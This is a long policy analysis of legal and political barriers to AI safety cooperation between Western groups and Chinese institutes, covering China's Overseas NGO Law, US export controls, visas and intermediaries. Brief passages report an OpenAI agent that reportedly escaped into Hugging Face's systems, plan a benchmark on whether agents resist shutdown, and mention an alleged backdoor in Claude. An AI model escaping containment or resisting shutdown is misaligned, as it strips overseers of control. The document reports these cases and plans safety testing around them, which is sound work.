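The number of registered offices has grown every year for which counts exist, and temporary activities grew much faster. China Development Brief's *Temporary Activities* gives the figures for 2017. *The Statistics on ONGO Registrations and Temporary Activities by December 2019*, also from China Development Brief, translates a police report with the figures for 2019. Batke's *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (2022) counts offices and activities up to the middle of 2022, shortly before the project she worked on closed. Morgan Lewis gives the latest number of offices.

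| Date | Registered offices | Temporary activities filed since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 305 | 494 |
| End of 2019 | 511 | 2,442 |
| June 2022 | 611 | 4,257 |
| March 2026 | 728 | no figure |

In 2025, 62 foreign groups opened new offices, the most in five years. But few of the registered groups resemble those that work on catastrophic risk. Ye and Heiss found that 301 (51%) of the 593 offices registered by the end of 2021 belonged to trade bodies and industry associations, such as chambers of commerce. Charitable and humanitarian groups had 74, and human rights groups had none. The science and technology category included professional bodies such as the American Society of Civil Engineers, which may be the most useful precedent for a technical AI safety group.

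About half of temporary activities had some connection with education, and groups from Hong Kong started about half of them, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022).

It is much harder to say how many groups left. Some reports before the law took effect said it would apply to more than 7,000 organisations, but nobody had a reliable count, and many of the 7,000 may have worked in China only occasionally, so subtracting 728 from 7,000 does not give the number of departures. Holbig and Lang, in *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, found no immediate exodus, based on registration data and on interviews and fieldwork between 2016 and 2020. But they found that some Chinese groups and local officials had cut back or ended work with foreign partners before the law took effect, to avoid trouble, which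 registration figures would not show.

The experience of two environmental groups suggests that an organisation's methods affect how it can work in China. The Nature Conservancy, which describes its approach as non-confrontational, registered in May 2017 and may work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace, which has been in China almost as long but publicly criticises governments and companies, has no registered office. Ye and Heiss counted 67 temporary activities that it had filed instead, more than ten a year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Ye and Heiss's wider argument that the government enforces the law according to how useful or threatening it finds each group. ChinaFile similarly regards officials' discretion as deliberate, because it lets them keep out particular groups and subjects without a written rule.

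Human Rights Watch called the law another excuse "to crack down on civil society groups". The evidence supports this for groups that challenge the government. The main effects on other groups have been more paperwork and, as Holbig and Lang argue, gradual pressure to fit the Party's priorities. World Animal Protection, for instance, had worked in China since 2007 and registered two years after the law took effect.

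### A two-day workshop in Beijing

Suppose a British charity with no office in China wants to hold a workshop on AI model testing with a public university in Beijing on 15 and 16 June. The obvious route is to file it as a temporary activity.

The charity and the university first sign a written agreement. The university then obtains the approvals that state rules require, which for an international meeting can involve its own leadership and the authority above it. By 31 May it must send the Beijing police the agreement, proof that the charity legally exists, its own approvals, its bank details, and the purpose, place, dates and funding of the workshop. Peking University's research office lists the Overseas NGO Law among its pages on managing international scientific cooperation, so a large university is likely to know the procedure.

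Suppose the charity has £20,000 and spends £8,000 of it on flights it books in London. The other £12,000, for rooms, meals and interpreters in Beijing, must go through the university's account. The charity may not pay an interpreter in cash, send a speaker's fee directly to a professor, or ask a Beijing businessman for a donation towards the costs. By 16 July the two organisations must report their activities and spending to the police.

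The university might refuse at the start, and it does not have to explain why. The police can order the university to stop the workshop if they think it breaches Article 5. A session on whether China should accept foreign inspections of its data centres would be more likely to lead to such an order than a session on test methods. Changing the programme is also risky, because if the charity's staff add a policy seminar at a think tank the next day, they may be working outside the activity on file.

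Registering an office would make little sense for a single workshop. The charity could instead ask a British university to organise the workshop under Article 53, which would avoid the police filing. But if the charity paid for it without disclosing this, the police might treat the payment as covert financing of an activity, which Article 9 forbids. Alternatively, the Chinese university could run the workshop at its own expense and invite the charity's researchers as individual speakers. That looks safer, but the law does not say when a visiting speaker's work becomes an activity of their employer.

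A Chinese learned society could also be the partner, since it is usually a registered social organisation. In August 2026 the Ministry of Civil Affairs told national social organisations not to cooperate with, fund or take money from illegal social organisations, according to the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. The ministry complained that some bodies from China and abroad were operating as industry associations or learned societies without registering. Chinese authorities took action against 702 illegal organisations in the first half of the year. A properly filed workshop should not breach this notice, but a society's officers now have another reason to check a foreign partner's documents.

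Finally, the charity could hold the workshop in Singapore, where the Overseas NGO Law does not apply. The Chinese participants would then need permission to travel.

### Secrecy and data

Chinese researchers also face legal risks when they discuss advanced technology with foreigners. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining them. A researcher who wants to describe a dangerous weakness in a Chinese model to a British colleague cannot tell from the text whether the law covers this information, so the safest choice is to ask a superior or say nothing. Chinese officials reply to critics that every country protects its security by law and that lawful exchanges are not at risk.

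China's 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added a category of "work secrets" for information that is not a state secret but could do harm if an official body's staff leaked it. This matters most at state think tanks like CAICT, whose unpublished test results would greatly interest foreign laboratories.

Two Chinese laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, control the export of personal information and of "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the public interest. In March 2024 the internet regulator, the CAC, relaxed the rules so that data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a special procedure if it contains neither kind. An organisation may also assume that its data is not "important" unless the authorities have told it or announced publicly that it is.

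A table of safety test scores should be easy to share abroad. Real conversations between Chinese users and a chatbot are harder to share, because people tell chatbots about their health and finances, which the law treats as sensitive. An ordinary company that sends abroad sensitive information on 10,000 or more people in a year needs a security assessment from the CAC. Below that number, it generally still needs to file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. Researchers can avoid much of this by using invented conversations or by running the analysis in China and exporting only the results. Morgan Lewis warns that foreign non-profits face particular scrutiny when they send sensitive data abroad. Biosecurity projects must also follow rules on pathogen samples and human genetic data.

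### Permission to travel

Staff of public universities and state-backed laboratories normally need their employer's approval for a work trip abroad, and many employers hold their staff's passports. People with access to state secrets need official approval to travel abroad, and this restriction can continue for some time after they leave the job.

Travel limits have also reached private AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The newspaper said officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The officials believed Canada had done this on the United States' behalf when it detained Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018. Those who went anyway were to report their plans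 beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. *The Information* reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

The press reports of these limits relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing published no such rule, so it is hard to know how widely the limits apply. They have not stopped all travel. Concordia AI sent a delegation to San Francisco in October 2026, but it does not build frontier models. The charity might well be able to bring a professor of AI governance to the workshop in Singapore but not an engineer from DeepSeek, although the engineer would know more about how DeepSeek tests its models.

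### Sanctions on foreign institutes

China has also penalised particular foreign organisations. In 2019, after President Trump signed a law supporting protesters in Hong Kong, Beijing denounced five American-backed groups, including Human Rights Watch and Freedom House (Wu and Nie, 2021), and announced sanctions on all five.

In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, among the largest European centres for research on China. The sanctions covered ten Europeans and four organisations, and were a response to European Union sanctions imposed the same day on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry accused those on the list of harming the country's sovereignty and maliciously spreading lies. It barred the individuals and their families from entering China and restricted business with the organisations.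 MERICS rejected the accusations.

In April 2023 China applied similar measures to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that had hosted Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. China told its universities and other institutions to stop exchanges and cooperation with the think tank.

In April 2025, China lifted its 2021 sanctions on members of the European Parliament and on the parliament's human rights subcommittee, but not those on MERICS. Beijing can add or remove names at any time, so a Chinese university planning a joint event would need to check the current status of every foreign institute involved. The sanctions directly affect few organisations, but these include some of the best informed about China, and other scholars who depend on visits there can see what happened to them.

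## Western export controls, security rules and political pressure

The United States also restricts dealings with particular foreign organisations, several of which do AI safety research. Its export rules apply mainly to goods, software and unpublished technical information, and they allow Americans to meet people from a Chinese institute or write a paper with them. Some cooperation that the rules allow still fails because people fear breaking them or attracting political attention.

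### The Entity List

Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software and technology to foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a notice from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the procedure. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote.

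According to *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the licence requirement for listed organisations extends even to "EAR99" items, ordinary products that are not on the government's main control list. An office printer, for example, can normally go to a Chinese university without a licence, but not to a listed institute.

80,000 Hours names four possible partners in AI safety that are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, and official notices confirm all four listings. The department added Huawei in May 2019, chiefly over alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. That October it added SenseTime, known for facial recognition software (Federal Register, 2019), over repression and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations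 to the Entity List* (2019). In January 2025 it added Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, and nine affiliates, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025).

The fourth, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most awkward case because it regularly brings foreign safety researchers to Beijing. The Bureau listed it in March 2025 for developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes the Academy as saying it was "shocked" that a private non-profit research institution had been listed. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the Academy also said its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. None of this rules out military work, since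 an army can use public research too. But the Bureau's notice gives no evidence for the accusation, so outsiders cannot judge it.

Officials review licence applications for Z.ai and the Academy with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refuse by default. They agreed to consider some applications for SenseTime case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The licence requirement for the Academy also covers certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

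When one Chinese partner is restricted, a Western group can often find another. 80,000 Hours suggests six academic laboratories for safety research in China and flags only the Beijing Academy as restricted. But the rules change quickly. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, and in November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce.

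The Entity List does not restrict imports, so Americans may download Z.ai's open-weight models. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that one of these models helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua.

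### Deemed exports and published research

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, this can happen when a foreign national inspects the material, or when someone describes it aloud or in writing.

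If a charity in California lets a Chinese employee on a work visa read its unpublished source code, it may have exported the code to China under US rules on "deemed exports". The charity needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to an ordinary recipient in China. Most software for testing AI models probably counts as EAR99, a category that usually needs no licence in such cases, so the rules matter more to chip designers than to safety researchers. They stop applying to the employee once she becomes a US permanent resident. A visiting researcher from the Beijing Academy is a harder case, because sharing information with him could count as sharing it with his employer.

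The export rules protect open science by excluding most published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also excludes drafts that authors send to foreign co-authors or to the organisers of open conferences.

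Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, using controlled technology in fundamental research does not exempt it from export controls. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

A bigger problem for AI safety is that researchers cannot publish everything. If test questions are public, developers can train their models on them, and the scores lose their meaning. Questions about making biological weapons may be dangerous to publish at all. Once researchers decide to keep such material secret, neither exclusion covers sharing it with a listed partner.

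### A joint benchmark with a listed institute

Suppose an American charity and the Beijing Academy want to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for whether AI agents resist attempts to shut them down. They plan to write 1,000 tasks, publish 800 along with the software that runs them, and keep the other 200 secret. The table shows how the export rules probably apply, though a real project would need a lawyer.

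| Step | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the design of the tests | Free | No controlled information needs to change hands |
| Share public papers | Free | The rules do not cover published papers |
| Share the 800 tasks and their software | Free | Both sides intend to publish them |
| Send the charity's private code | Licensable, but officials would probably refuse | Even EAR99 software needs a licence |
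| Send AI chips or a server | Licensable in theory, blocked in practice | The presumption of denial applies |
| Give remote access to computers in the United States | Unclear | The chips stay put, but software or technical information may not |
| Pay the Academy's researchers | Free under the export rules, with conditions | A salary is not a product, software or technology |

Renting out computing time has generally not counted as exporting the chips, but a login that lets the Academy's staff read controlled source code can count as a release of that code. In guidance from May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that companies may need a licence to provide computing power if they know that a Chinese customer will use it to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to chips under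 the controls, so the charity would need to check the current law.

On salaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that people have no obligations under these rules if neither their item nor their activity is subject to them. But eCFR's *Control Policy* also describes limits on what Americans themselves may do to support Chinese military intelligence. The Bureau accuses the Academy of defence work, so the charity would want to know exactly what the Academy's researchers do. The payments would also have to comply with the Overseas NGO Law.

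The US Treasury keeps a separate list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do any business. If a Chinese partner were on this list, Americans would legally need the Treasury's permission to pay its staff, and might need it even to edit its papers.

The two partners could avoid exchanging the 200 secret tasks if each wrote 100, ran them on the same models and published only the scores. Nothing secret would then leave the United States. Open-weight models would suit this best because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. These company policies go further than the Entity List.

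Another option is to develop the benchmark as part of a technical standard. Since July 2024 the export rules have excluded EAR99 and some other low-level technology and software when it is released for standards work. Fenwick's *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies* explains that such releases need no licence, even when restricted organisations take part. The participants must intend to publish the standard, or be working on one already published. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes an earlier definition of the permitted work as "the development, adoption or application of any standard". A test method that a standards body plans to issue would fit that wording much better than a private project between two institutes.

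### Visas, vetting and clearances

In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September, and the Biden administration kept the ban. American policy has since become hard to predict. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in unspecified critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

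Britain requires postgraduates from China and many other countries to pass security vetting before they study AI or other sensitive subjects. It extended the vetting in 2020 to subjects with uses in advanced conventional weapons, and in 2021 to visiting researchers. *The Guardian* reported 1,104 refusals in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. The scheme had grown by then, and the figures cover all nationalities and subjects, so they do not show how many Chinese AI researchers it kept out.

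Scientists of Chinese origin who work in the United States have faced criminal investigation. From November 2018 to February 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, though many cases were still open and some defendants had never appeared in an American court.

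Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in *PNAS* in 2023. Of these scientists, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the whole group. Joint projects would often depend on these scientists, because many of them speak both Chinese and English and know laboratories in both countries.

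Working with China can also limit Americans' later careers. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that spending a lot of time in China or staying in close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get a security clearance. 80,000 Hours has also heard that even visiting China may exclude people from some Western government jobs. Yet the US government's Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees, list China as a preferred destination.

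Investigators assess security clearance applications individually, so nobody can tell a student in advance how much a year in Beijing will count against her. A job at a listed organisation such as the Beijing Academy would probably count against her more than a language course.

### Congress, copied models and proposed sanctions

Members of Congress have also attacked legal research ties. In September 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that involved both US defence funding and Chinese partners. The House then backed a measure to deny federal science funding to researchers with certain Chinese ties, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill that December. The measure would have affected university professors far more than charities with only private donors. The US government has separately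 stopped funding some risky pathogen research in China. In Britain, ministers and the security service MI5 warned the heads of leading universities in April 2024 that hostile states were targeting their research.

Another dispute concerns distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distil their own models, but American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build rival models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The figures come from monitoring by Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

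The argument intensified after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Xiao writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, which China's commerce ministry criticised as a double standard. American officials also considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese national database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

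These disputes could easily affect safety research. Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it thousands of unusual questions, which a company looking for distillation may find suspicious. Sanctions would have a greater effect. If the US Treasury put Moonshot AI on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, an American charity might have to end even a joint paper with the company's staff, which would be allowed if the company were only on the Entity List.

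### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference legally based in the United States, confused these lists. It announced that American law stopped it from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a government search tool that covers several lists. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the change effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

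Senior Chinese researchers resigned from the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott.

The organisers apologised within days. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to restrict anyone more than the law required. The revised policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and people or institutions affiliated with them, so being on the Entity List does not by itself exclude anyone. The narrower rule still affects many organisations. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* puts the number of Chinese SDNs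 at about 873.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that, despite the apology, the science association still refused to count papers from that year's conference when assessing scientists' work. One researcher at a Chinese university was undecided about submitting, partly because his collaborators in other regions and companies had different constraints. Chinese scientists could still lose professional credit because of a ban that American law had not required.

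Universities have also hesitated less publicly. After the United States added SenseTime to its Entity List in 2019, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint project with the company (WorldECR, 2019). The review was sensible because the project might have involved exports, but the listing did not require the university to end all contact.

### Security benefits and lost cooperation

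When the United States added the Beijing Academy to the Entity List, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the country would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries", according to Inquirer's *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a more specific reason for caution about safety research. Many methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable, and more controllable AI is more useful to an army. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter.

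This is a good reason to control advanced chips and some unpublished techniques, but not to avoid Chinese researchers at a conference, where the papers are public anyway. RAND itself favours contact on less technical subjects, such as how companies should report incidents, partly because the United States may need those relationships later.

The best evidence that export controls can go too far comes from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Its *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) reports that after the Bureau placed Huawei under export restrictions in 2019, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies when restricted organisations took part, and those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The Bureau made an exception for Huawei in 2020 and a wider one in 2022,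 but it had meanwhile restricted over 400 more organisations under provisions that the exceptions did not cover.

In 2024 the Bureau concluded that losing influence over standards threatened national security far more than releasing low-level technology did, and it removed such releases from the export rules. It relied heavily on comments from companies that wanted lighter rules, and it did not count the meetings Americans had missed. But it had little reason to exaggerate the harm its own controls had done.

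The evidence on AI safety is mostly testimony. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and wants them to be able to talk without fearing that this will make future travel harder. Xiao gives no figures and works at a Chinese institute that takes part in such talks, but the survey of scientists of Chinese descent is consistent with this account. Xiao suggests meeting online or in a third country. Meeting in Singapore would avoid the need for American visas, but an American would still need a licence to describe controlled technology to a listed institute.

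## China specialists and intermediary organisations

A Western charity that plans to meet a Chinese institute needs someone who knows both sides to work out whom to invite and how to explain the meeting's purpose. A lawyer can advise only on whether the meeting is allowed. The 2018 guide called for a few such specialists and warned the effective altruism community against promoting its ideas to the Chinese public.

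### A few close contacts instead of a campaign

The warning came from mistakes 80,000 Hours had made in Britain and the United States. It became known early on for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Years later, many people still thought this was its main advice, although it had often said otherwise. 80,000 Hours calls this "lock in". Old articles stay online, and first impressions are hard to change. The risk is greater in China, where the government censors the media and is wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from below. If the authorities blacklist an organisation, it can do almost nothing to recover.

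The existing English texts were also poorly suited to China. Many of them encourage readers to give to charities in Africa, but Chinese donors seldom give abroad. 80,000 Hours suggested that a Chinese introduction might quote Mozi instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer. Mozi argued for concern for all people in about 400 BCE.

Translating key terms into Chinese also caused problems. Early supporters translated "effective altruism" literally as 有效利他主义. The phrase sounded foreign, and the word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice. The last two characters, 主义, are the "-ism" in the Chinese word for socialism, so the phrase also sounded like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the computer game *Resident Evil*, so a researcher who used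 it in a grant application might not be taken seriously.

Todd set out an alternative in a companion post, *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Supporters would first talk to friends, to community members who spoke the language, and to people those two groups knew. Once there were about 100 of them, they could start writing materials and test these on one another before publishing anything. Todd would give up thousands of readers for a few dozen colleagues because he thought a highly engaged person might put in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter and use it ten times as effectively, and so have a hundred times the impact, though these multipliers are only illustrative.

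### Replies from people who built groups

Organisers from several countries replied to Todd's post. David Moss, who had surveyed local groups, pointed out that most of the post's arguments were against mass publicity, not translation itself. Leaders of small groups had told him they wanted something to read in their own language, and he doubted that a group could grow to 100 people without it. Todd answered that in practice people who translate a book go on to promote it widely.

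An organiser from the German-speaking countries agreed with Todd. Two introductory books had been published there in German, but most of the more advanced material was still in English. Journalists kept asking about charitable donations and quoting Singer's views on infanticide. A Czech organiser largely disagreed. He thought that talented people who were told to wait would find something else to do, and that personal contacts were harder to make than they seemed to people in Oxford, where attending one conference would have cost more than his monthly disposable income from academic work. But he accepted that China was an extremely difficult case.

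A Chinese national living in the West also broadly agreed with Todd, but thought that his alternative, private meetings, might be no safer than publishing because the Chinese government watches foreign movements that recruit people. The evidence for this was second-hand and came from missionary friends, who had said about ten years earlier that the police monitored their activities and limited them to fewer than 20 people.

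The experience of a student group at New York University's Shanghai campus later gave this concern some support. Its founder describes the group in *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*, signed "Arghya". The group began in September 2022 and ran an eight-week course, which it advertised without using the movement's vocabulary. Of the 12 participants in the final term, nine attended every meeting, about four took a full or trial pledge to donate, and one strongly considered a career in AI safety. Although the group was small and discreet, much as Todd advised, the committee that approves student clubs worried about foreign influence, particularly the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Administrators pressed the group to meet off campus or merge with another club. Organisers also kept leaving to study at the university's other campuses, and the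 group stopped indefinitely.

The caution about translation has eased since then. According to gpcn's *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, the growing group of China specialists helped get two books on catastrophic risk published in Chinese, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They still avoided broad publicity. In 2022, Open Philanthropy began recruiting bilingual people to translate web content on AI safety and related subjects. According to *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, the funder wanted good material to reach people who do not read English. Todd later wrote that he had come to favour expansion more, provided that a capable team of native speakers leads it, and gave the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example.

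One group has gone further and tried writing publicly in China. Its Manifund proposal, *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, seeks money to promote a localised "effectiveness mindset" and train students and professionals. The organisers are anonymous and give almost no details of their past work, which may protect them but leaves donors with little to check.

None of this makes a strong case for public campaigning in China. The advice to delay translation looks weaker, because a book for specialists is unlikely to determine how the public sees a whole movement, and Chinese researchers can judge the book for themselves.

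### What a specialist needs to know

A specialist of the kind 80,000 Hours wanted needs to know China and a problem such as AI or pandemics, and also needs the trust of Western organisations. Even a scholar who understands Chinese ministries very well cannot give a charity usable advice if she does not know what the charity is trying to achieve.

English speakers take about four times as long to learn Chinese as to learn most European languages. 80,000 Hours estimates that efficient full-time study leads to fluent conversation in 6 to 18 months, but that formal written Chinese takes at least several years. At the prices in its guide, a year of a university language course in Beijing would cost roughly $18,000 to $20,000, including living expenses. 80,000 Hours counts someone as having good knowledge of China after at least three years of studying relevant subjects or living there. Less demanding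 introductions include a six-week discussion course that the China & Global Priorities Group ran in 2023 and *China x AI Reference List* (2025), which updates the course's readings.

Two Concordia AI staff members held the scholarships that the 2018 guide recommends. Jason Zhou, a senior research manager, held the Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua, and Kwan Yee Ng held the Yenching Scholarship at Peking University. Ng then worked with Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*, she has managed Concordia AI's contacts with the United Nations, its participation in the global AI safety summits and its Track 2 talks. She also helped write an international scientific report on AI safety that 30 countries supported.

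Other specialists work inside larger institutions. A specialist at a Western AI company could warn colleagues how Chinese readers will take an announcement, or start a research project with a Chinese university. Translators can advise Chinese publishers on technical terms. In its guide to AI careers, 80,000 Hours says that citizenship matters most for jobs close to the Chinese government, including most think tank research, and usually matters little for work on coordination. Since October 2025, China has tried to attract more foreign scientists and engineers with a new K visa. Studying abroad can make Chinese citizens more useful as go-betweens, but those who do so for more than six months may lose the chance of some public sector jobs at home.

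80,000 Hours thinks the typical person on this path will have little impact. To have a large impact, someone would have to be in the right place when important decisions are made and have good enough judgement to improve them. AI would also have to be as consequential as many people expect, and coordination would have to be possible but not bound to happen anyway. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. 80,000 Hours still recommends the career because success could matter a great deal and knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs.

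### How many specialists there are

The 2018 guide expressed the hope that the effective altruism community would have at least ten people with good knowledge of China within a few years. Four of them might cover AI, two biological risk and two foreign relations. According to the guide, reaching that number might take 30 or more people seriously trying the career, within a network of over 100.

In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI. The estimate rests on two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worked full time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them dealt with this subject. The second guess was based on a count at two organisations, the Partnership on AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where three of 60 staff, or 5%, worked on China. Applied to 1,000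 people, that share would give about 50. Because the sample is so small, counting one more or one fewer person would have changed the result to about 67 or 33.

The two numbers do not show whether the community reached its target. The 2018 target included only effective altruists, but from several fields, and many people in a network of 100 would have other jobs. The 2021 estimate included anyone who worked full time on AI coordination. 80,000 Hours has since updated its list of Chinese institutions to 2026 but kept the 2021 estimate.

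The number is probably higher now. Concordia AI was hiring in late 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, and several Chinese groups now working on AI safety did not exist in 2018. There is much less sign of growth in biosecurity and nuclear policy, where Schneider found the worst shortage.

### How intermediary organisations work

Unlike the student group in Shanghai, an organisation can keep its contacts when one specialist leaves. Concordia AI is the main Chinese example. GovAI's *Brian Tse* calls it a social enterprise, an organisation that pursues a public purpose at least partly by trading.

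Much of Concordia AI's work is supplying information. It published its first report on AI safety in China in 2023 and has also written one on Singapore. In July 2026, its *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the China report with an interactive website. It also runs its own tests, including tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests, and reports the results every quarter.

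Concordia AI also chaired the frontier AI session at a December 2023 forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and held its own forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Tse has advised leading AI companies and think tanks, according to *Brian Tse* (Bush China Foundation).

These services support one another. For example, a British laboratory might want to know whether a Chinese company tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons. It can look up how the company's models did in Concordia AI's tests, ask Concordia AI who is responsible for safety at the company, and perhaps meet that person at the next forum. Without an intermediary, the laboratory might take months to find the right person.

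Other intermediaries do only part of this. The Safe AI Forum mainly organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists. The Oxford China Policy Lab is a group of Oxford researchers who study China and emerging technology and write for policymakers. The Safe AI Forum would lose most of its purpose if senior scientists stopped attending, while the Oxford group could continue to publish without any Chinese partner.

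### Money and independence

Intermediaries in China have few sources of funding because Chinese philanthropy for AI safety hardly exists and the Overseas NGO Law makes foreign grants difficult to accept. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, by a Chinese critic, describes a founder who paid for everything himself because he could not work out how to get Western non-profit funding. His was the only group in China doing technical alignment work that the critic knew of. Western intermediaries can accept grants more easily, but only a few large funders support this kind of work, so a programme could end if one of them changed its priorities.

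Selling advice is an alternative, but it can create a conflict of interest. A group that AI companies pay for advice has a reason not to embarrass them, which matters if it also tests their models. Outsiders can judge how serious the conflict is only if the group publishes who pays it and how much, and not all Chinese safety groups do.

An intermediary also has to stay acceptable to two governments. Tse advises the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the federation that announced the boycott of NeurIPS. He is also an affiliate of GovAI in Britain. These positions are much of why he is useful to foreigners. They could also make it risky for Concordia AI to criticise a Chinese ministry, and an American politician might see them as evidence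 that Concordia works for Beijing.

Colville reflected such doubts in a China Media Project article, where he complained that Concordia AI amplifies official promises. He did not cite any false statement by the group or claim that the state controls it.

Three of its staff, Zhou, Ng and Tse, had already made the case for cooperation in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* (2024). They argued that China was much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed. They noted that an expert draft of a Chinese AI law and a plan by two American senators had similar provisions for a national oversight body, licences and incident reporting. Colville's worry applies here, because both documents were only proposals. Their similarity shows that some experts thought alike, but it is weak evidence of what either government would do.

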